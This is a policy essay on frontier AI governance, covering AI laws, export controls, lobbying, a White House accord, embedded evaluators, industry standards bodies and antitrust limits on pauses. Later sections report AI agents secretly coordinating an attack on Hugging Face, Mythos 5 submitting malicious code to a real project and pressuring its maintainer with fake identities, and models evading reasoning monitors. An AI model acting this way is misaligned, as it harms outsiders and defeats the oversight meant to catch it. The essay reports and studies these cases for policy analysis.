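*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. Regulation was only part of the reason, since engines and instruments also improved and airlines lose customers after a crash. But regulators turned the lessons of each accident into rules for every airline, which no single company could have done.

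Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversight failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. From 2009, Boeing itself managed the employees who did this work. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It later made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know about the change.

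According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay that Boeing itself considered potentially catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the delay but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported possible undue pressure.

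A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying. The FAA grounded the plane only after China, the EU and many other authorities had done so. Weeks before the first crash, Congress had expanded the delegation of certification work to manufacturers, in a law for which Boeing had lobbied.

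This looks like a case of weak capture. By Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018 to 2022, which includes both crashes, flying was far safer than it had been half a century earlier. The FAA went wrong where it relied on people whom Boeing paid and managed, and Congress has since given the agency the power to approve those people. Foreign regulators also acted as a check when the FAA hesitated, which is a reason against giving any one agency sole authority.

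AI would be harder to regulate than aircraft. An airliner stays in production for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months. Regulators also learned about aircraft safety from accidents, but waiting for accidents would be too dangerous with catastrophic AI.

### What the law now requires

European and American rules differ greatly in their penalties and in how much of them the public can read.

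| Rule | What it requires of frontier developers | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document models and summarise the training data. For the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
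| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing. Developers may give the government early access to models | None | Since 2 June 2026 |
| US export controls | Obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to a controlled model | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | For two Anthropic models, from 12 June 2026 |

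A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. For banned practices such as social scoring, the EU can fine a company up to 7% of turnover, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). California's maximum fine is much smaller, at $1 million. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

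An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

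### Enforcement in Brussels and the states

The EU's AI Office can order corrections and run its own tests. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe.

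The Hugging Face attack exposed a possible gap in the Act, because the models were still in testing and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if the courts accept that reading, the regulator can act only after a model has escaped.

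An open letter called on EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties in the EU AI Act depend on what companies declare about themselves.

California's law, SB 53, has a worse version of the same weakness, because each company writes the framework it must follow. Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a compliance document that was much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The compliance document sets out levels of risk, but Gallagher found that it attaches no binding safeguards to them.

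In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against a model with this rating acting on its own aims. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Gallagher, whose group monitors AI companies' promises, complained that no independent body existed to settle such disputes before a release and that nobody was making companies follow their own rules.

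### Licensing by letter in Washington

*America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) describes how the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, avoid creating a regulator and shield developers from liability. Within three months, the government was deciding which models Americans could use.

President Trump's order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mild. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order expressly rules out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence.

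Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationalities that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

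Outsiders can't check whether the government was right about the danger. Its order was an unpublished letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic privately negotiated the terms for lifting the order, so the next developer has no rule to follow.

Other companies took notice, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. In July the government reportedly approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with Democrats, argues that a programme is voluntary only in name if the government punishes companies that stay out. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October,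 Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered.

This is a serious problem for the third premise. Voters can't judge a rule they haven't seen, and a court will struggle to review a decision without published reasons. A president could also use such a system to favour friendly companies. However, these events show that regulation can be unaccountable, not that it has to be. They also show that it can be fast, since the Commerce Department acted within hours while Congress had still passed no federal AI law.

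### Companies that ask for rules

Anthropic has made more specific proposals for regulation than most developers, so its proposals are a good test of whether companies ask for regulation for their own advantage. It published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. In October it shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices, as CNA (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*) and other outlets reported. Amodei then outlined a further proposal in his November essay.

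| Proposal | Grounds for blocking a model | Who could block it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | A significant risk of catastrophe | The government, with safeguards against abuse | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework |
| October draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Federal law would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
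| November essay | Unacceptable risk, or dangerous abilities without matching safeguards | A government agency or an authorised third party | Federal law would be a minimum, and states could go further in most areas |

The June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total computing) by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Outside evaluators would review a developer's tests, and penalties would rise with its worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The November essay adds a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor.

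Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

The thresholds address much of the first complaint, because small start-ups would be exempt. A well-funded challenger would still have to comply, with less revenue than Anthropic to cover the costs. But the waiting period would probably help challengers catch up by slowing the leading company. In his June essay, Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and said that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

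A better criticism of the October bill is that it would have weakened regulation. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", but weaker in some key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The October bill would also have let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, which would have created a conflict of interest similar to the one Boeing's employees had.

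Anthropic also had a respectable reason to want a judge involved, because the government had just shut down its best models by letter. Bullock pointed out that people who care about safety might still limit emergency powers if they don't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the need for a court but said the company would revise the section on state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas.

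Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that Anthropic intended to steer policy away from the public interest, and the public record doesn't settle whether it did. The record does show that a company can support strong regulation in an essay while sending legislators a weaker text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a related pattern in a frontier developer's blueprint for federal rules, which gave far more detail on how to override state laws than on how to measure the risks.

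### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Companies also spent money on the people who write the rules. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and later got $25 million back, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes. The remaining $40 million is less than Meta makes in sales in an hour and a half.

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised $125 million in 2025 to spend on the midterms. Much of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

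Direct lobbying cost much less. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

These sums fit Stigler's theory, since companies with billions at stake can easily outspend the people who bear the risk. The theory fits less well with the split in the industry, where Anthropic's money opposed that of OpenAI's president. The money also didn't decide the election. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites. Companies probably have more influence over details that few voters follow, such as whether a government may block a model that poses a "significant" risk or only one whose danger is "foreseeable" and "imminent".

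## Industry self-regulation and outside evaluators

While Congress debated AI bills in 2026, the largest developers began setting up checks of their own. They promised President Trump that outsiders would audit their safety controls, let some evaluators into their offices, and started planning a body to write common standards. If such checks worked well enough, the public wouldn't have to guess at a company's motives, because someone independent would have examined its conduct.

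### What an evaluator needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company thinks outside evaluators need. They should have the skill to assess the most capable models, which includes knowing how a test can mislead when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also be independent, so they must not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the other two requirements are access to information about how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

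Anthropic's list leaves out anyone with the power to act on an evaluator's findings. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds 80% of serious problems and can publish 90% of those it finds, and someone makes the company fix half of the published problems. Only 36% of the serious problems get fixed. Access that let the evaluator find every serious problem would raise that to 45%, while a regulator that made the company fix every published problem would raise it to 72%.

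Having the power to act doesn't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from the Federal Reserve's supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but didn't make it fix them in time.

Few people can check an outside evaluator's work, so the public has to trust the evaluator's competence and honesty instead of the developer's. This is an improvement if the evaluator gains nothing from a favourable result.

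### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

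Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

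The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. But Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which the signatories agree that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

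Outsiders can check some of this more easily than most of the 2023 White House commitments, because whether a company has an outside auditor is a yes-or-no question. The fourth layer also gives the findings to people who can act on them, although at Meta, Zuckerberg could replace the directors on the committee.

Earlier promises without penalties have a poor record. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox suspected that careless firms had joined to improve their reputations. Responsible Care had no compulsory outside audits then, so the accord may do better.

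### Could the FTC enforce it?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord because companies can adapt it as the technology changes. They can also pick a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The auditor might find a flaw before it harms anyone, and after an accident its reports would help a court tell recklessness from an honest oversight.

Cato looks to the Federal Trade Commission to supply the missing penalties. Because the companies made their promises in public, the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks them. It did something similar when it charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy.

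But the FTC would have to show that a company had misled people, which is hard when the company promised something as vague as "robust" controls. A company that promised an outside audit would have kept its word even if it hired a lenient auditor. The decision to sue would also fall to federal officials serving a president who wants AI firms to police themselves. State attorneys general can enforce similar laws and have been more willing to go to court.

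Cato is concerned that a new developer that never signed would have no obligations, and that smaller companies had no say in standards that courts might one day apply to them. Nobody has said whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, or whether the government could respond to a bad one with export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Cato thinks this leaves the president far too much discretion.

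Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, objects that companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. Better auditing doesn't answer this objection, because under the accord the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If the company had chosen to accept a 1% chance of disaster, the auditor could still truthfully report that its controls worked as intended.

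### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks before the accord, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed a more demanding version of the accord's third layer. Every frontier developer would admit a permanent team of embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

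Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Their terms turned out to be quite different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A narrow question for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Employees can share information much as they would with a colleague | Freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
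| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Includes the internal messaging system, Slack |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay or veto | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays |

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are allowed to say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as long as they don't reveal what it hides. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

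OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

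OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had rushed a test and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

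Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing good partners, but adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check was the main job in Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

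OpenAI's assessors will still see unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see. But an assessor with one question, a list of approved colleagues and no access to Slack probably won't come across unexpected problems the way an employee can. On these terms, Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to what both companies promised.

### What METR saw of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and then let three outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

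The researchers' 91-page report was the fullest account of the incident, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. It revealed how the agents made their plans and tried to hide them. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. For the other seven weeks or so, the public has OpenAI's own 38-page report, which covers the whole period in less depth.

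More time would not have solved every problem, because the researchers used AI models similar to the agents under investigation to help analyse what had happened. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found this analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Even with complete access, evaluators may miss things if they can't read everything themselves and can't fully trust the software they use to read it.

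METR thinks that outside investigators of serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out why the models misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also describes an earlier METR report from May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models. That report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so companies sometimes voluntarily give evaluators embarrassing information.

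Developers may not give outside evaluators all the relevant information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI has not yet had to answer this in court, and California may count incidents differently from METR. But a state attorney general can legally demand documents, whereas METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it.

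### Who pays the evaluators

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks embedded evaluation will fail because of how evaluators would be paid. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. It argues that if evaluators earned similar salaries, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic's success. If they instead earned perhaps a fifth as much while working alongside Anthropic's staff, they would eventually apply for jobs there. The able ones would move into the industry, and the rest would be much less capable than the people they were checking.

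Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei prefers to compare it to banking, where government examiners work alongside bank staff. But the law requires those examiners, and Karpf argues that industry captures its monitors when no government backs them.

METR's funding is unlike Andersen's, because METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Anthropic's deal with Accenture is much closer to that arrangement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* puts the deal at $1 billion over five years. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm and separated from it shortly before the Enron scandal. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Andersen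 was also big enough to survive losing Enron, whose fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue.

The American Conservative objects to METR's personal ties. Some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karpf also complains that AI safety is a very small world. These ties are a fair reason to want several evaluators, though METR's report on OpenAI shows that it will publish findings unwelcome to a developer.

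Amodei also agrees with Karpf more than Karpf acknowledges. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and that Amodei wants companies to start voluntarily because laws take time. The two disagree about how useful voluntary evaluation is until a law passes, and whether it makes a law less likely.

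Lawmakers have ways of dealing with the conflicts of interest that arise when evaluators are paid by the companies they evaluate or later take jobs there. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a public board to inspect auditors, limited the consulting they could do for companies they audit, and made them wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a client.

Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a trial in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory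 met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar pool, but Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry, and in December its members founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants.

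The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades plants from 1 to 5, and its president has traditionally announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO can't fine anyone or shut a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency above it, can do both.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study, concluded that INPO had done a great deal to make American plants safer but depended on the NRC to back it up. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had resisted INPO's criticism for years. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board how badly its managers had performed, and the top executives left.

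In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's lid. Inspectors from both INPO, the industry's own oversight body, and the NRC, the federal regulator, had missed the damage.

AI developers also have less reason to help each other than the utilities did. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so one company could teach another a safer procedure without losing customers. Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which makes plants more candid with it but leaves the public little to judge them by.

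### Wall Street's self-regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, has much stronger powers than INPO. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join. FINRA can fine or suspend its members, or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court indicated that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

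Even these powers have not kept bad brokers out. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as others to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that half were working in the industry again within a year. The economists could count the offenders because FINRA, unlike INPO, publishes the records of those it oversees.

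FINRA is also a doubtful template for regulating catastrophic risk. It gets much of its evidence from complaints by customers, who usually find out when they have lost money. An AI model that hides what it can do prompts no complaints until it is too late to prevent the harm.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported that CNN's sources traced the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body that would test advanced models before release, with independent experts and government oversight. He argued that most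 of its money would have to come from industry so that it could attract good engineers and pay for computing. Industry funding would help with Karpf's concern about salaries, but the body would still depend on money from the companies whose models it tests.

*The Information* reported in late September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight, because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to the summary of the reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Standards Authority would write rules for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not said how it would enforce its rules.

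Without a government overseeing it, the authority would share the label FINRA uses for itself but have fewer powers than INPO had. Brokers obey FINRA because they can't do business without it, but an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave. Meta might never join, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Expulsion would hurt a company only if others treated non-members worse, for example if insurers charged them more or government agencies refused to buy from them.

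The power to certify auditors is also less reassuring than it sounds, since American accountants largely policed themselves until Enron collapsed.

Smaller companies fear the opposite, that the authority would be too powerful. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wants guardrails too, but objects to three large competitors writing them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards.

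### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The word "cartel" also raises a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause in AI development is in form an agreement to stop making and selling products, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

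Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but a pause by one company achieves little. If they all sign a contract to pause, the risk is high. A middle option is for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, though one company's failed test would still stop another from selling.

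The features that make a pause work are a commitment, a duty to notify rivals, a way to check on them and a punishment for cheating. These features also make the pause easier to attack in court, because someone suing would use them to prove that an agreement existed.

Arguing that an agreement promotes safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI developers, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

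Other kinds of cooperation seem safer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety tests, shared reports of incidents and near misses, and shared computing for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. None of this cooperation requires a company to hold back a product, but fear of a lawsuit may still discourage companies from taking part.

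On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman and Musk agreed, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. This looks difficult to prove, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without some sign that they agreed on it, and executives can praise the same essay without making any commitment to each other. A signed agreement to slow down would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

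Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can probably share test results now but would take a serious risk by agreeing not to release models before a set date. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

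Guidance would be quicker than an exemption from Congress, but federal officials can only promise not to sue companies themselves. They can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. An exemption could, but it would also make real collusion easier to hide. Companies that are allowed to discuss when to release models can easily start discussing what to charge for them. Felstead wants only a narrow mechanism, with conditions that keep it from becoming cover for a cartel.

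Stock exchanges had the same problem, and the courts solved it by asking whether a public regulator oversaw the conduct in dispute. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a dealer sue the exchange under antitrust law for cutting off his connections to its members, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it rejected a suit over fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. If Congress had a regulator oversee the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the authority's rules would have some force, and members who followed them would probably be safer from lawsuits. Congress could also order developers to pause when their models reach a set level of danger. Companies that obeyed would not be conspiring, though Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming.

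## The argument that no developer, corporate or public, can be trusted

A law that ordered developers to pause would still leave open who may build powerful AI afterwards. Some people think nobody is fit to do it. They reason like this:

1. Powerful AI could do harm that nobody can undo, or give whoever controls it power that nobody else can check.
2. No developer can yet reliably make such a system safe.
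3. No developer's motives are checked well enough to rule out abuse.
4. So nobody should be trusted with it, whether a company or a government.

The argument requires only that even the best developer falls short of the very high standard that the first premise sets. It allows that some developers are honest and that some are better than others. A carmaker can accept a 1% chance of a recall, but a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

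### A test that reached real people

Some of the best recent evidence on competence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. After its first attempts failed, the model attacked a real software project on the internet, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed.

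The institute then replayed the episode in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this did not reduce the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

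The test was unusual because Anthropic's normal safeguards were off. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, so training evidently makes a difference. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. They studied only cybersecurity tests, so nobody knows how common this behaviour is in other settings.

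If developers can't guarantee that a model will behave well, the next best option is to catch it when it doesn't. Companies now often use a second language model to read an AI agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. For example, newer models solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

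Anthropic's account differed slightly from the institute's. The company said its internal systems would have flagged the Mythos 5 attack immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look harmless.

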